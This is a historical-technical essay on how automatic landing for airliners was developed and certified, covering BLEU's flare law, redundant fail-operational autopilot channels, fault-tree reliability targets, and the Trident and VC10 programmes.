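Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(11² + 12²), or about 16. If errors of this size had persisted to touchdown on a runway 150 feet wide, about three aircraft in ten would have missed it. With perfect control but the same beam, about one in eight would still have missed, so a better autopilot alone couldn't solve the problem.

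The beam wandered partly because buildings reflected it. BLEU used magnetic leader cables for the last part of the landing, which ran about a mile along each side of the runway. The cables carried alternating current, and equipment in the aircraft compared their magnetic fields to find the line midway between them. Cables long enough to guide the whole approach would have been too expensive and difficult to install, so aircraft used the radio beam until they were close to the runway.

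### The flare law

For height, BLEU used a radio altimeter. Taylor's team made the aircraft follow this rule, where H is height and dH/dt is its rate of change, which is negative in a descent:

H + k × (dH/dt) = 0

The rule makes the rate of descent equal to H ÷ k, so the aircraft descends more slowly the lower it gets. Its height follows an exponential curve:

H = starting height × e^(−t/k)

Taylor found that a k of about 4.5 seconds worked best. With this value, the aircraft descends at 10 feet a second at a height of 45 feet and at 2 feet a second at 9 feet. Because the rate would reach zero only at zero height, an aircraft on this curve would get ever closer to the runway without touching it.

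Adding a constant to the height solves this. Taylor wanted to touch down at about 2 feet a second, and 2 × 4.5 is 9, so the constant is 9 feet:

(H + 9) + 4.5 × (dH/dt) = 0

The curve now levels out 9 feet below the runway, so the aircraft touches down while still descending. If the aircraft has been descending at 10 feet a second, the flare begins when H + 9 equals 45, at a height of 36 feet. The flare lasts 4.5 × ln(45 ÷ 9), or about 7 seconds.

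| Time since the flare began | Height | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 36 ft | 10 ft/s |
| 2 seconds | 20 ft | 6.4 ft/s |
| 4 seconds | 9.5 ft | 4.1 ft/s |
| 6 seconds | 2.9 ft | 2.6 ft/s |
| 7.2 seconds | 0 ft | 2 ft/s |

The same law works when the wind changes the rate of descent along a fixed beam. An aircraft descending at 8 feet a second in a headwind starts its flare at 27 feet instead of 36.

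Taylor was surprised to find that pilots landing by eye followed a similar curve, with a k of only about 1.5 seconds. To slow the descent by the same amount, from 10 feet a second to 2, a pilot with that k would begin at 12 feet and finish in 2.4 seconds. This flare requires a peak upward acceleration of about 0.2 g, whereas the automatic one needs only 0.07 g. The gentler automatic flare requires less from the servos but uses about 500 feet more runway at 120 knots.

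It also depends heavily on the altimeter. If the altimeter reads 2 feet too low, the aircraft touches down about a second late, nearly 200 feet further along the runway. Easson wrote that the altimeter BLEU developed could distinguish heights 2 feet apart near the ground. But a radio altimeter measures the distance to whatever is below it, and Taylor considered uneven ground before the runway a major difficulty.

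American engineers at Indianapolis tried to avoid this by bending the descent beam so that it became less steep below about 50 feet. An aircraft could then flare without extra equipment or a switchover at a critical moment. Watts and Setzer reported some very gentle touchdowns, but the results varied with turbulence and with the adjustment of the coupler. They estimated that vertical control would have to be at least ten times better for landing than for an automatic approach.

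### The complete system

BLEU demonstrated the whole system, including an automatic throttle, on 3 July 1950. The aircraft was more likely a de Havilland Devon transport than the larger Vickers Varsity that some accounts name. Easson, who worked at BLEU from 1955 to 1958, said it was a Devon and that the Varsity did not make its first fully automatic landing until 11 November 1954.

Automatic landing then had low priority until the Royal Air Force requested it for its nuclear bombers in 1954. If Britain faced a nuclear attack, the bombers would have to disperse to other airfields in any weather, according to *The night London Airport was mine*, a memoir by a BLEU test pilot.

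By October 1958 the Blind Landing Experimental Unit could show its automatic landing system to newsreel companies. Its brief for them, *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), described a landing that began as an ordinary coupled approach. Once the aircraft was steady on the descent path, the pilot selected automatic landing and from then on only watched the instruments. At about 300 feet, an automatic switch began to bring in the landing equipment. At about 50 feet, the automatic throttle slowly closed the throttles to slow the aircraft before touchdown.

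At about 20 feet, just before touchdown, the autopilot removed the drift by swinging the nose into line with the runway. In a crosswind of 15 knots, an aircraft flying at 120 knots has to point about 7 degrees into the wind to stay over the centreline. If it landed like that, its wheels would hit the runway partly sideways. The autopilot couldn't straighten the aircraft much earlier, because the wind would then start to carry it to one side. After touchdown, the pilot disconnected the equipment and steered along the runway with the help of an instrument.

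Most of this was added to existing equipment. According to McManus in *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, BLEU found that an extended standard autopilot could land an aircraft when used with a radio altimeter and an automatic throttle.

Automatic landing took much adjustment to get right. Easson flew on most of the trials of a Canberra jet bomber in 1957 and 1958, and at first the aircraft tended to touch down on its nosewheel. By June 1958 he had recorded a landing "nicely on main wheels" in his logbook, and in August the pilot had his hands and feet off the controls.

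BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958, mostly in Canberras and Varsities. In *Blind Landing*, Charnley (1959) reported that the system landed much better in all weathers than pilots did by hand in good visibility. Charnley ran BLEU and had an interest in its success, but his comparison used measured landings, and the system's accuracy was no longer much in doubt. The Vulcan bomber made its first automatic landings soon afterwards, and the Royal Air Force accepted the system for service in 1961.

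### The American preference for a pilot in the loop

American officials had long favoured having the pilot fly the landing with the help of better instruments and displays. A pilot who is already steering doesn't have to take over suddenly if an autopilot fails, and the aircraft doesn't need spare autopilots.

The British thought the pilot had too little information, however good the instruments. They expected the problem to get worse because newer airliners landed faster and might give the pilot a poorer view downwards. In the four seconds that the London flight takes to descend its last 50 feet, a pilot would have to recognize an error on the instruments, correct it and judge the flare.

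Americans were also developing automatic landing systems. Bell Aircraft put most of its system's equipment on the ground, where a radar tracked the aircraft and a computer sent steering commands to the aircraft's autopilot. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Bell Aircraft Automatic Landing System* (1957) reports that 22 of 29 completed approaches reached touchdown, including a few that pilots flew by hand. On one approach, the aircraft levelled off about 5 feet above the runway and then began to dive, so the pilot disconnected the autopilot. On another, it levelled off at 10 feet and flew past the touchdown point. The testers abandoned two more approaches when the controls moved violently, apparently because of a fault in the ground equipment.

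The FAA decided to try the British system itself. In 1960 it bought a DC-7, a four-engined airliner, from American Airlines. Thompson, in *FAA DC-7B N464*, quotes a 1962 journal as saying that the aircraft reached BLEU's base at Bedford in October 1961 and had made about 320 automatic landings by May 1962. According to the journal, the FAA thought the system had already been shown to be able to land an aircraft, and wanted to learn whether the pilot should control the aircraft or monitor the equipment during an automatic landing.

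Vice and Muir concluded in *Evaluation of the BLEU Automatic Landing System* that the DC-7 made consistently good automatic landings, and that it landed about as well with an improved ILS localizer as with leader cables. This mattered for airlines because many airports had no room for the cables. BLEU had already landed aircraft with the localizer alone by 1958, though only at a good site, and better aerials soon made the cables obsolete.

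Easson, who had left BLEU before the DC-7 arrived, wrote that the trials convinced the FAA, which strongly supported fully automatic landing from then on. The debate had shifted from whether an automatic system could land accurately to what would happen if it failed.

### A single channel

Every BLEU system up to the DC-7 trials had a single channel, so no backup could take over if it failed. Charnley called safety and reliability the outstanding problem for airline use. He discussed ways to monitor the system, including giving the pilot an independent picture of the runway. Taylor had thought this kind of display impracticable as a means of landing.

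The 2,000 landings were little help with this. Even if none of them had ended in an accident, the true accident rate could have been as high as about one in 670, at 95% confidence. Airlines would need a rate closer to one in ten million. The landings also came from several types of aircraft whose equipment the engineers kept changing, so the record didn't describe any one system.

A single channel could fail without warning. If the altimeter stuck at 36 feet just as the flare began, the flare law would keep dividing 36 + 9 by 4.5 and commanding a descent of 10 feet a second. The aircraft would hit the runway 3.6 seconds later at five times the intended rate. With no second height reading to compare with the first, the autopilot could not detect the fault. In fog, the pilot would have to notice it from the other instruments, and Vice and Muir had found the DC-7's instruments inadequate for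 monitoring an automatic landing in very poor visibility.

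## Redundancy and the failure-rate target for automatic landing

Designers of earlier autopilots relied on a pilot to correct failures. For landings in thick fog, British engineers decided that the equipment had to keep working after a failure and finish the landing.

The older reasoning still worked for Category II. In *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft*, Saul and Wilson (1963), who worked for Douglas, proposed equipping the DC-9 with one autopilot and a monitor that would disconnect the autopilot before a fault could move the controls far. The pilot and copilot would each have a flight director, an instrument that shows which way to steer. Saul and Wilson counted the autopilot and the two pilots as three ways of flying the approach, and concluded that the aircraft didn't need a second autopilot. But the pilot still had to see the runway from 100 feet or climb away.

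### One accident in ten million landings

Britain's Air Registration Board (ARB), which set airworthiness standards for civil aircraft, specified numerically how safe the landing equipment had to be. Engineers had been working on the question since at least March 1960, when R. W. Howard and G. S. Bishop of the autopilot manufacturer Elliott Brothers wrote a paper on it for one of the Board's committees (cited in Howard, 1992, *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*). In November 1961 the Board issued Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing*. *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) cites Paper 367 in a review of how aviation helped to develop numerical safety goals.

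The target was no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings made with the system. According to *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's* (Osder, 1967), a report for NASA, the Board wanted to keep the accident rate for all landings from rising above one in a million, and it wanted the automatic system to fail no more than once in ten million landings.

The second figure is a tenth of the first, probably to leave a margin. At the existing rate, ten million landings would produce about ten accidents. A landing system that met its target would cause one, so airlines could introduce it without noticeably changing the total, even if crews, weather and airports caused as many accidents as before. *The necessity for all weather operations* called the target a higher level of safety than anyone had yet attained.

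Osder thought there was something odd about this caution. Approach and landing were the most dangerous part of a jet's flight, and inaccurate approaches appeared to be the largest single contributor to the accidents. Automatic guidance might have prevented most of those. Flight safety specialists were therefore calling for automatic landing as an urgent safety measure, while the people planning to use it in fog hesitated because they feared it would make flying more dangerous.

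Test flights could not show that a system met the target. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in ten million, an airline would need about 30 million landings without an accident, or 82 years of flying at 1,000 landings a day. Webber and Page (1963), in *The BAC One-Eleven and All Weather Landing*, wrote that manufacturers should instead show in theory, "by rigorous fault analysis", that a system met the target. Engineers would measure how often each part failed, work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, and calculate how often those combinations would occur.

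The same approach later spread to the rest of the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all aircraft systems together became less than one accident in ten million flying hours. Dividing this among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gave a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

### One failure at 50 feet

Suppose the jet from Madrid is landing in thick fog at Heathrow and has just begun its flare at 50 feet. Under the version of BLEU's flare law that McManus described, the jet descends at one-fifth of its height per second, or 10 feet a second at first. Just then, a radio altimeter sticks at 50 feet.

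A single-channel system would fly the jet into the runway without flaring, as BLEU's would have done with a stuck altimeter.

A fail-passive system compares two altimeters. If it allows them to differ by 5 feet, it detects the fault after half a second, at a height of about 45 feet. It then disconnects, like a pair of yaw damper channels, and leaves the controls roughly where they were. A pilot who takes another second to react is at about 35 feet, still descending at 10 feet a second. If the pilot can see enough of the runway, he or she has time to flare by hand. Otherwise the pilot has to go around with the throttles already closing, and the wheels may touch the runway before the engines respond.

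A fail-operational system has a third altimeter. If two altimeters read 45 feet and one reads 50, the system ignores the one that disagrees and completes the flare without any action from the pilot.

After that failure, the fail-operational system has only two good altimeters, so a second fault would make it disconnect. The crew therefore uses the alert height to decide whether to continue. They go around if a channel fails above that height, even though the system could still land, and continue the landing if it fails below.

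At 300 feet, for example, the jet is about 25 seconds from the runway and can climb away easily, so the crew has no reason to land without the spare channel. At 50 feet a go-around is risky, and a second failure in the few seconds left is very unlikely. Osder described a similar rule in a Douglas and Sperry programme to develop the DC-9 for Category IIIa. The crew had to abandon the approach if the landing system failed above 100 feet.

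That DC-9 design was a compromise. It would disconnect safely after any failure, but it could continue the landing after only about 85% of failures because the designers hadn't triplicated everything. If one of the other failures occurred below 100 feet, the pilot would have to take over with the flight director.

### The Trident, the VC10 and the L-1011

Designers found several ways to make a landing system fail-operational. Hawker Siddeley's Trident, a short-haul jet for British European Airways, used three channels. Stewart's *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963) explained to general readers how two good channels could outvote a faulty one. The Trident's makers had planned for automatic landing from the outset, according to *Automatic Landing* (1964), which described the aircraft's Smiths SEP.5 flight control system.

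The Trident's channels kept disconnecting when nothing had failed. Each of the three channels had its own servo, and the servos worked together through torque switches. If one servo pulled hard enough against the other two, its switch tripped and disconnected it. But small mismatches, like those between yaw damper channels, also made healthy servos pull against each other.

Suppose the three channels command 4.0, 4.1 and 4.4 degrees of elevator. If the linkage is rigid, the third servo constantly strains against the others, and a gust that increases the difference may trip its torque switch. To prevent this, the engineers built a controlled amount of play, which they called lost motion, into the torque switches. With half a degree of play, the third servo exerts no force until it is half a degree out of line. The play has to be small because it also delays the detection of a real fault.

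The Vickers VC10, a long-range jet, had two complete autopilots. Howard (1963) explained in *The Practical Design and Testing of the Automatic Monitoring System in the VC 10* that each one checked itself, mostly by comparing its main computer with a separate monitor. If the computer and monitor disagreed, that autopilot disconnected and the other took over automatically. The VC10 didn't need a vote because each autopilot could detect its own failure.

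Howard's team didn't duplicate every part. They tested some directly, for example by checking the signal strength in the ILS receiver. They checked each servo by comparing its position with its command, since a growing gap between the two means that something has broken. The automatic throttle used the same idea. It had two airspeed sensors but only one motor, and the second sensor would reveal a failure in almost anything between the first sensor and the motor's gearbox.

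Nuisance disconnects mattered less on the VC10, because a second autopilot could take over. Howard considered one every 50 hours acceptable for safety. If each autopilot disconnected at random that often, both would disconnect in the same 30 seconds about 3 times in 100 million landings, which is within the ARB's target. The specification allowed only one per 1,000 hours for each monitored section, because pilots would lose confidence in an autopilot that disconnected every few flights, and mechanics would spend time looking for faults that weren't there.

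Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner designed in the late 1960s, had four channels. *Design and Development of the Fail Operative Automatic Landing System (1969)* describes new electronic voting methods that let the designers compare signals before they reached the servos. If four channels vote together, the system can lose one and still have a majority of three, so it remains fail-operational. If designers instead group the four in two pairs, the system behaves more like the VC10's.

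### How redundancy reaches the target

To see what the extra channels achieve, suppose a channel fails on average once every 1,000 hours and the landing depends on it for 30 seconds, a little longer than the jet takes to descend the last 300 feet.

chance of one channel failing = 30 ÷ (1,000 × 3,600) ≈ 8.3 in a million

With a single channel, this is about 80 times the ARB's target. If three independent channels vote, the system loses the landing only when two of them fail in the same 30 seconds. There are three possible pairs:

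chance of losing two of three channels = 3 × (8.3 in a million)² ≈ 2 in ten billion

That is almost 500 times better than the target. The table compares this arrangement with the others, using the same failure rate for every channel. For the VC10, the main computer and its monitor each count as one channel, and an autopilot disconnects if either fails.

| Arrangement | Failures needed to lose the landing | Chance in 30 seconds |
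|---|---|---|
| Single channel | One | 8 in a million |
| Three channels voting | Any two | 2 in ten billion |
| Two self-monitored autopilots | One in each autopilot | 3 in ten billion |
| Four channels voting | Any three | 2 in a million billion |

The last figure is unrealistically low because it assumes that channels fail independently. Some faults, known as common-cause failures, disable several channels at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply. If just 1% of channel failures have a common cause, the chance of losing every channel is 1% of 8.3 in a million, or about 8 in 100 million. This is 400 times the figure for three independent channels and most of the failure rate the target allows. At 2%, the system misses the target, and adding a fourth or fifth channel doesn't help. The safety case therefore depended more on keeping the channels independent than on how many there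 were.

It also depended on the short exposure. Over an hour instead of 30 seconds, each channel would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of losing two of three would be 3 in a million, or 30 times the target. Multiplying the time by 120 multiplies the risk by 14,400, or 120 squared, because two channels have to fail. With three channels and a 30-second exposure, engineers in the 1960s could make a double failure very unlikely, even though they couldn't build an autopilot that would almost never fail.

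### Keeping the channels apart

Much of the work on the VC10 went into preventing common-cause failures. Howard described how the main computers and the monitors had separate power supplies, and separate electrical connectors so that two pins touching couldn't affect both. Where their wires had to share a duct, an insulating barrier ran between the bundles. The airspeed sensors took their air pressure from separate openings on the outside of the aircraft, since ice, an insect or a bird could block one.

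The BAC One-Eleven, a smaller jet, used much of the VC10's technology. Webber and Page wrote that its full automatic flare system would have two pitch servos driving separate elevator cables. Each of its two automatic systems would normally have its own generator. The One-Eleven was a short-haul aircraft but needed as much equipment as a large one, so a landing system might add 9 or 10% to its price, compared with 3 or 4% for a long-range jet.

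Complete separation could cause problems of its own. On the VC10, small differences in the measured rates of pitch and roll made the outputs of the main computer and its monitor differ enough in some disturbances to disconnect the autopilot. The designers fixed this by sending the same gyroscope signal to both. A faulty gyroscope could then affect both, so the designers tested every gyroscope failure they could think of. The worst effect was a less comfortable ride, so they accepted this common cause of failure.

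### Fault trees and hidden failures

To calculate a system's risk, engineers have to find every combination of failures that matters, but a complicated autopilot has too many to list. Howard argued that comparing the main computer with a monitor made the task manageable. Any fault that affects only the main computer will make its output differ from the monitor's, so the analyst needn't study every component. Instead, the analyst can concentrate on the comparator and on places where one fault could affect both the computer and the monitor.

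Fault trees, which American engineers developed for missiles in the early 1960s, structure this search. The engineer puts the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough, the engineer joins them with an OR gate and adds their small probabilities. If several things must happen together, the engineer uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent.

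For a simplified pair of self-monitored autopilots, the tree looks like this:

loss of the landing = first autopilot fails AND (second autopilot fails OR changeover switch is stuck)

At the failure rate used above, each autopilot has a chance of about 17 in a million of disconnecting in 30 seconds. Suppose the changeover switch sticks once in 10,000 hours, and nobody notices until it is needed or checked. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the last check was on average 500 hours before a landing, so the switch has a 5% chance of already being stuck.

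chance of losing the landing ≈ 17 in a million × 5% ≈ 8 in ten million

This is eight times the target, even though the switch is ten times more reliable than a channel. The short exposure doesn't reduce the chance that the switch is stuck, because it could have failed at any time since the last check. If the crew or an automatic self-test checks the switch 6 minutes before landing, its chance of being stuck falls to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of losing the landing falls to about 4 in ten billion.

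Self-tests before landing were especially useful for equipment that the crew didn't use earlier in the flight. Saul and Wilson gave the DC-9's radio altimeter a self-test because it only began to work close to the ground. But a test has to exercise the part that might have failed, and checking that an altimeter has power doesn't reveal a dead warning circuit.

Howard preferred equipment that exposed its own faults. The VC10's autopilot stayed engaged only while its comparator produced an alternating signal. If the computers disagreed, a wire broke or the comparator failed, the signal stopped and the relays opened. A switch elsewhere in the autopilot protected against a sudden change in the pitch setting. If the switch stuck, the pilot's pitch wheel would stop working the next time someone engaged the autopilot, so the pilot would report the fault before a second one made it dangerous.

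Monitors and extra channels also add parts that can fail. Osder wrote that monitors were often more complex than the devices they checked, and concluded that "safety is thereby bought at the expense of reliability". Passengers were safer, but airlines had more equipment failures and delays.

### What redundancy can't catch

Redundancy protects against parts that break, but not against a mistake that all the channels share. If the designers had chosen the wrong constant in the flare law, three identical computers would calculate the same bad flare, and the comparator would detect no difference between them. Adding a fourth copy of the computer wouldn't help, so engineers had to find such errors by analysis, simulation and test landings.

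Working sensors can also mislead all the channels in the same way. Uneven ground before the runway, which had already worried Taylor, affects every radio altimeter on board at once. International recommendations were that airports avoid changes in slope from the point where an aircraft on the descent path would be at 75 feet, because the altimeter would begin to guide the automatic flare there. Osder reported that most of the inadequate sites in an earlier survey still hadn't been fixed several years later.

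The ILS localizer was a more serious weakness. All the receivers on board follow the same beam, so they follow any bend in it together. Even a transmitter within its permitted tolerances could cause trouble. Osder calculated that an aircraft reaching 100 feet with its localizer needle a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge of the scale could miss a 150-foot-wide runway completely if nobody corrected its alignment. At half that deflection, it could still touch down dangerously close to the runway's edge.

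A pilot in clear air would see the error and steer back to the centreline, but in Category III fog the pilot might not see it until too late, and the landing system would report no fault. Osder expected airports to need something other than the localizer for these landings. But better aerials and stricter control of the ground around them made the localizer accurate enough at selected runways.

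## How automatic landing entered airline service, and what the record proved

In March 1964 a Trident made a fully automatic landing at Bedford. That month a minister told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's V-bombers already had automatic landing systems, but that the Trident and VC10 would need extensive trials to meet the stricter civil standards. He expected the two airliners to operate in poor visibility by 1969, according to Hansard (1964), the official record of parliamentary debates. British European Airways (BEA) didn't get permission to land its Tridents in Category III fog until 1972.

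### The automatic flare

BEA began by automating only the flare. In 1964, *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology* described this step, called "Autoflare", as the first towards fully automatic landing. Once the crew could see the runway, they switched off the autopilot's roll channel and a pilot steered by hand. The autopilot still controlled pitch and flared the aircraft, while the pilot watched for deviations and could disconnect it.

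Pitch was automated first because it depended less on the airport's equipment. At about 200 feet the autopilot could stop following the descent beam and hold the pitch attitude of the last several seconds until the aircraft's radio altimeter triggered the flare. Roll depended on the localizer all the way to touchdown, and few localizers were accurate enough. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* reports that Elliott Brothers planned the same order for that aircraft, partly so that pilots would gain confidence in the flare.

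The Air Registration Board approved the Trident's two-channel system for automatic flares on 3 June 1965. A week later, BEA used it on a flight from Paris to Heathrow. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade journal notice from the time, describes the 80 passengers as the first to experience an Autoflare landing, so a pilot was probably still steering. Airways Magazine's *6/10/1965*, like many histories, nevertheless calls it the first automatic landing of an airliner in scheduled service. In November the Minister of Aviation, Roy Jenkins, said a completely automatic system needed more research and development before certification (Hansard, 1965).

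The Board had to base its first approval on tests and analysis, because no scheduled flight had yet landed automatically.

Engineers then automated the throttles, using the radio altimeter to close them during the flare. As airports improved their localizers, crews could leave the roll channel connected until the aircraft was lower, and eventually until touchdown.

### When passengers first landed in dense fog

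Some accounts date a Trident's landing at Heathrow in about 40 metres' visibility to 4 November 1964, and others to 4 November 1966. Because the day and month match, one of the years is probably a mistake. If passengers were aboard, 1964 must be the wrong year, since the Board had not approved even the automatic flare by then.

*Trident Autoland*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, dates the landing to 1966 and identifies the aircraft as G-ARPB, which had made about 1,500 automatic flares by then. It probably carried no paying passengers on that landing either. The Trident wasn't approved even for Category II until 1968, so a scheduled flight would have been far outside its permitted limits.

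A Caravelle flown by the French airline Air Inter has a better claim to the first passenger landing in Category III weather. It made the landing on a flight from Lyon to Paris on 9 January 1969, according to a passage quoted in the same forum discussion. A forum is weak evidence, but the date fits the French approval a few weeks earlier.

### From Category II to Category IIIB

The Trident gained Category II certification in February 1968. The approval covered coupled approaches, automatic flares and full automatic landings, as *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology* reported the following year. The captain still had to see the runway from 100 feet.

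The evidence for this step came mainly from the manufacturer. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) says Hawker Siddeley satisfied the Board with many landings in its test Tridents. BEA reportedly had to wait another year for permission to use Category II limits in service.

Automatic landing tests of the Caravelle had begun at Toulouse by 1963. By early 1967, Caravelles had reportedly made 10,000 automatic approaches, 3,500 of them to touchdown. France approved the Caravelle for Category III in December 1968. Contributors to the forum discussion disagree about the approval date, perhaps because some mean the aircraft's certification and others the airline's permission. They also disagree about whether the autopilot flared the aircraft or the pilot took over at 50 feet.

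For Category III, BEA could add evidence from its own flights. The Trident carried a recorder that sampled 64 measurements and stored them on magnetic tape, so engineers could examine an automatic landing without relying on the crew's impressions. In May 1972 the Trident gained Category IIIA approval, which allowed it to make automatic landings when the pilot couldn't see well enough to land by hand.

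Category IIIB, in 1975, added the problem of steering along the runway after landing. At 120 knots an aircraft covers 100 metres in 1.6 seconds, so a pilot who can see only that far has little time to notice a drift and correct it. The Trident's automatic system steered with the rudder after touchdown, and a display gave the pilot steering guidance if that system failed. Another instrument measured speed and distance along the runway to help the crew find the turn-off.

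| Step | What was newly allowed | Who approved it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident, June 1965 | Automatic flare with passengers, in good visibility | Air Registration Board | Tests and analysis |
| Trident, 1968 | Automatic landing in Category II, with the runway in view from 100 feet | Air Registration Board | The manufacturer's test landings |
| Caravelle, December 1968 | Landing in Category III | French civil aviation authority | Tests since 1963 |
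| Trident, 1972 | Automatic landing in Category IIIA | Civil Aviation Authority, the Board's successor | Tests, analysis and recordings from airline flights |
| Trident, 1975 | Category IIIB, including the run along the runway | Civil Aviation Authority | The same, plus three years with Category IIIA approval |

Lockheed's L-1011 entered service in 1972 with automatic landing designed in from the start. That May, an L-1011 carrying employees and reporters flew from California to Dulles, near Washington, under automatic control from takeoff to landing. Writers often credit the L-1011 with Category IIIc approval, which the FAA never granted.

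### Runways, traffic control and crews

An airline gained nothing from a Category III aircraft at an airport that couldn't support Category III landings. The aircraft needed a localizer signal that stayed accurate to the end of the landing run, and the crew needed runway lights they could see in fog. In 1969 the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which flew the VC10, expected unsuitable ILS equipment to delay its Category IIIA approval more than its aircraft or crews would.

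Controllers also had to space arrivals farther apart in fog, keeping each aircraft back until the one before it had landed and was well clear of the localizer beam. During a long spell of fog in December 2006, this extra spacing roughly halved Heathrow's landing rate, even though most airlines there had suitable aircraft.

Crews needed new procedures because a few lights seen through fog are easy to misread, especially for a pilot who is also flying on instruments. After several accidents in poor visibility, BEA divided the work between two pilots. One flew the approach on instruments while the other looked for the runway and took over to land only if the aircraft was in the right place. Regulators also began to require a minimum reported visibility before a crew could start an approach.

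BOAC planned to train half its captains and all its co-pilots by January 1970, when it hoped to start Category II operations. It would then need operational approval from the Board of Trade, a government department.

Automatic landing was worth paying for only where fog was common. When British Airways ordered the Boeing 757 to replace its Tridents, a Boeing vice president couldn't understand why the airline cared about Category III. North America then had only two or three runways where an aircraft could make full use of it. British Airways had twelve on its domestic network, four of them at Heathrow.

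### Why the VC10 lost its landing system

The VC10 programme began well. One Super VC10 made more than 150 automatic touchdowns in the first phase of its trials, and in 1967 BOAC made its first automatic landing on a scheduled flight. The tests went beyond the intended limits. For example, the aircraft landed successfully with a 12-knot tailwind, although its approved limit was 10.

But the third aircraft that BOAC tested flared for too long and touched down gently but well along the runway. The flare computer's settings were too narrow to allow for the small aerodynamic differences between individual aircraft, so tests on one aircraft hadn't shown how another of the same design would land. The engineers reprogrammed the computer to accept larger differences, and it worked in flight tests that winter.

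The changeover between the two autopilots was a more serious problem. Lumsden, who worked at BLEU at the time, wrote that when the first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step. The resulting jolt made the second one disconnect too. Under the failure rates used earlier, each autopilot has a chance of about 17 in a million of disconnecting in the last 30 seconds. If half of those failures also disconnect the second autopilot:

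chance of losing both = 17 in a million × 50% ≈ 8 in a million

That is about 80 times the Air Registration Board's target of one in ten million, and no better than a single channel would achieve. An analysis that treated the two autopilots as independent would not have shown this.

The aircraft gained Category II certification in 1969, and BOAC began gathering evidence from in-service automatic landings for the Board of Trade. The airline was pleased with their accuracy. It asked pilots to use the system in good weather to build their confidence, but some saw erratic behaviour and unexpected disconnects.

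The engineers kept modifying the system, but it took too long to find out whether each change had worked. To be 95% confident that a repair had reduced disconnects to fewer than one per 1,000 hours, they would have needed about 3,000 hours without a disconnect, or 300 days for one aircraft flying 10 hours a day. If they changed the equipment again in the meantime, they would have had to start over.

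The disconnect rate never became acceptable for Category III. Fog was rare on BOAC's routes to Africa and Asia, so the airline had little reason to keep paying for improvements. In 1973 it decided to remove the automatic landing equipment and return the VC10s to Category I limits. The Tridents, which flew mostly to foggy European cities, kept their equipment.

### Landing by hand with a head-up display

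Some engineers questioned whether landing in fog needed a fail-operational autopilot. Brown and Gurney (2016) reopened the question in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, which went online in 2016 but dates from decades earlier, when both worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment. They pointed out that engineers had set the requirements nearly ten years before they wrote, and had since learned more about fog, displays and airline operations.

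A head-up display projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can follow it while looking for the runway. A computer works out the same corrections an autopilot would make, and the pilot moves the controls. The display doesn't need the sharp radio picture of the runway that Taylor had thought impracticable.

In 1989 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand in Category III weather, using a head-up display in a Boeing 727. The display cost less than a full automatic landing system and suited smaller aircraft. European regulators had years of experience with fail-operational autopilots and didn't want to weaken the standard, so they were reluctant to approve systems that used the display. They were particularly reluctant to approve a less reliable autopilot monitored by a pilot through the display. British Airways, which was considering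 a regional jet too small for a full system, worked with Alaska Airlines and Boeing to show that this combination was feasible.

With a head-up display, an airline could land in worse weather without giving the autopilot authority over the landing. The pilot stayed in the control loop, as American officials had wanted in the 1950s.

### What 50,000 landings can show

By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, and Concordes nearly 1,500. VC10s had made 3,500 before BOAC's successor gave up the system. People often cite experience like this as the reason regulators allowed each new step.

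On the most favourable reading of the record, none of these landings ended in an accident caused by the system. The Trident's best-known fatal accidents of the period had other causes, including a stall on a test flight in 1966, a stall soon after takeoff in 1972 and a mid-air collision in 1976. None of the well-known accidents to VC10s or Concordes before 1980 resulted from an automatic landing either. Minor incidents may have received less attention.

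If a system completes a number of landings without an accident, then at 95% confidence:

highest plausible accident rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of landings

For 50,000 landings, this gives 6 in 100,000. A system that dangerous would cause three accidents in 50,000 landings on average, but would have a 5% chance of causing none. The table applies the formula to the records available at different times, assuming no accidents in any of them.

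| Record | Landings | Highest plausible accident rate | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC10, first phase of trials | 150 | 2 in 100 | 200,000 times |
| Trident G-ARPB, 1966 | 1,500 | 2 in 1,000 | 20,000 times |
| Caravelle, early 1967 | 3,500 | 9 in 10,000 | about 9,000 times |
| All Tridents, to 1980 | 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 600 times |
| Needed to meet the target | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | equal |

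The Tridents took about 15 years to make 50,000 automatic landings. At that pace they would have needed 9,000 years to make 30 million. They would have needed 3 million landings even to show that the accident rate for automatic landing was no worse than the existing rate of one in a million.

So experience alone could not have justified the steps to Category III, but it was much better for measuring common failures. Suppose crews used three autopilot channels for an hour on each of 50,000 flights, and each channel failed once per 1,000 hours. Engineers would see about 150 channel failures, enough to check the failure rate in their fault trees to within about 16%. Disconnects and poor touchdowns were also common enough to count, and the VC10's long flares showed up after only a few aircraft.

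Common-cause failures are much harder to measure, yet a rise in their share of channel failures from 1% to 2% was enough to make a three-channel system miss the target. In 50,000 hours, engineers would expect, on average, 0.5 common-cause failures at 1% and one at 2%. They couldn't distinguish the two rates with so few failures, so they still had to search the design for shared weaknesses.

### Using a safe record to justify the next step

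In *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how much confidence a safe record can justify. If we know almost nothing about a system except that it has run for some time without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. On this basis, 50,000 safe landings would give even odds of another 50,000 without an accident, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 500,000.

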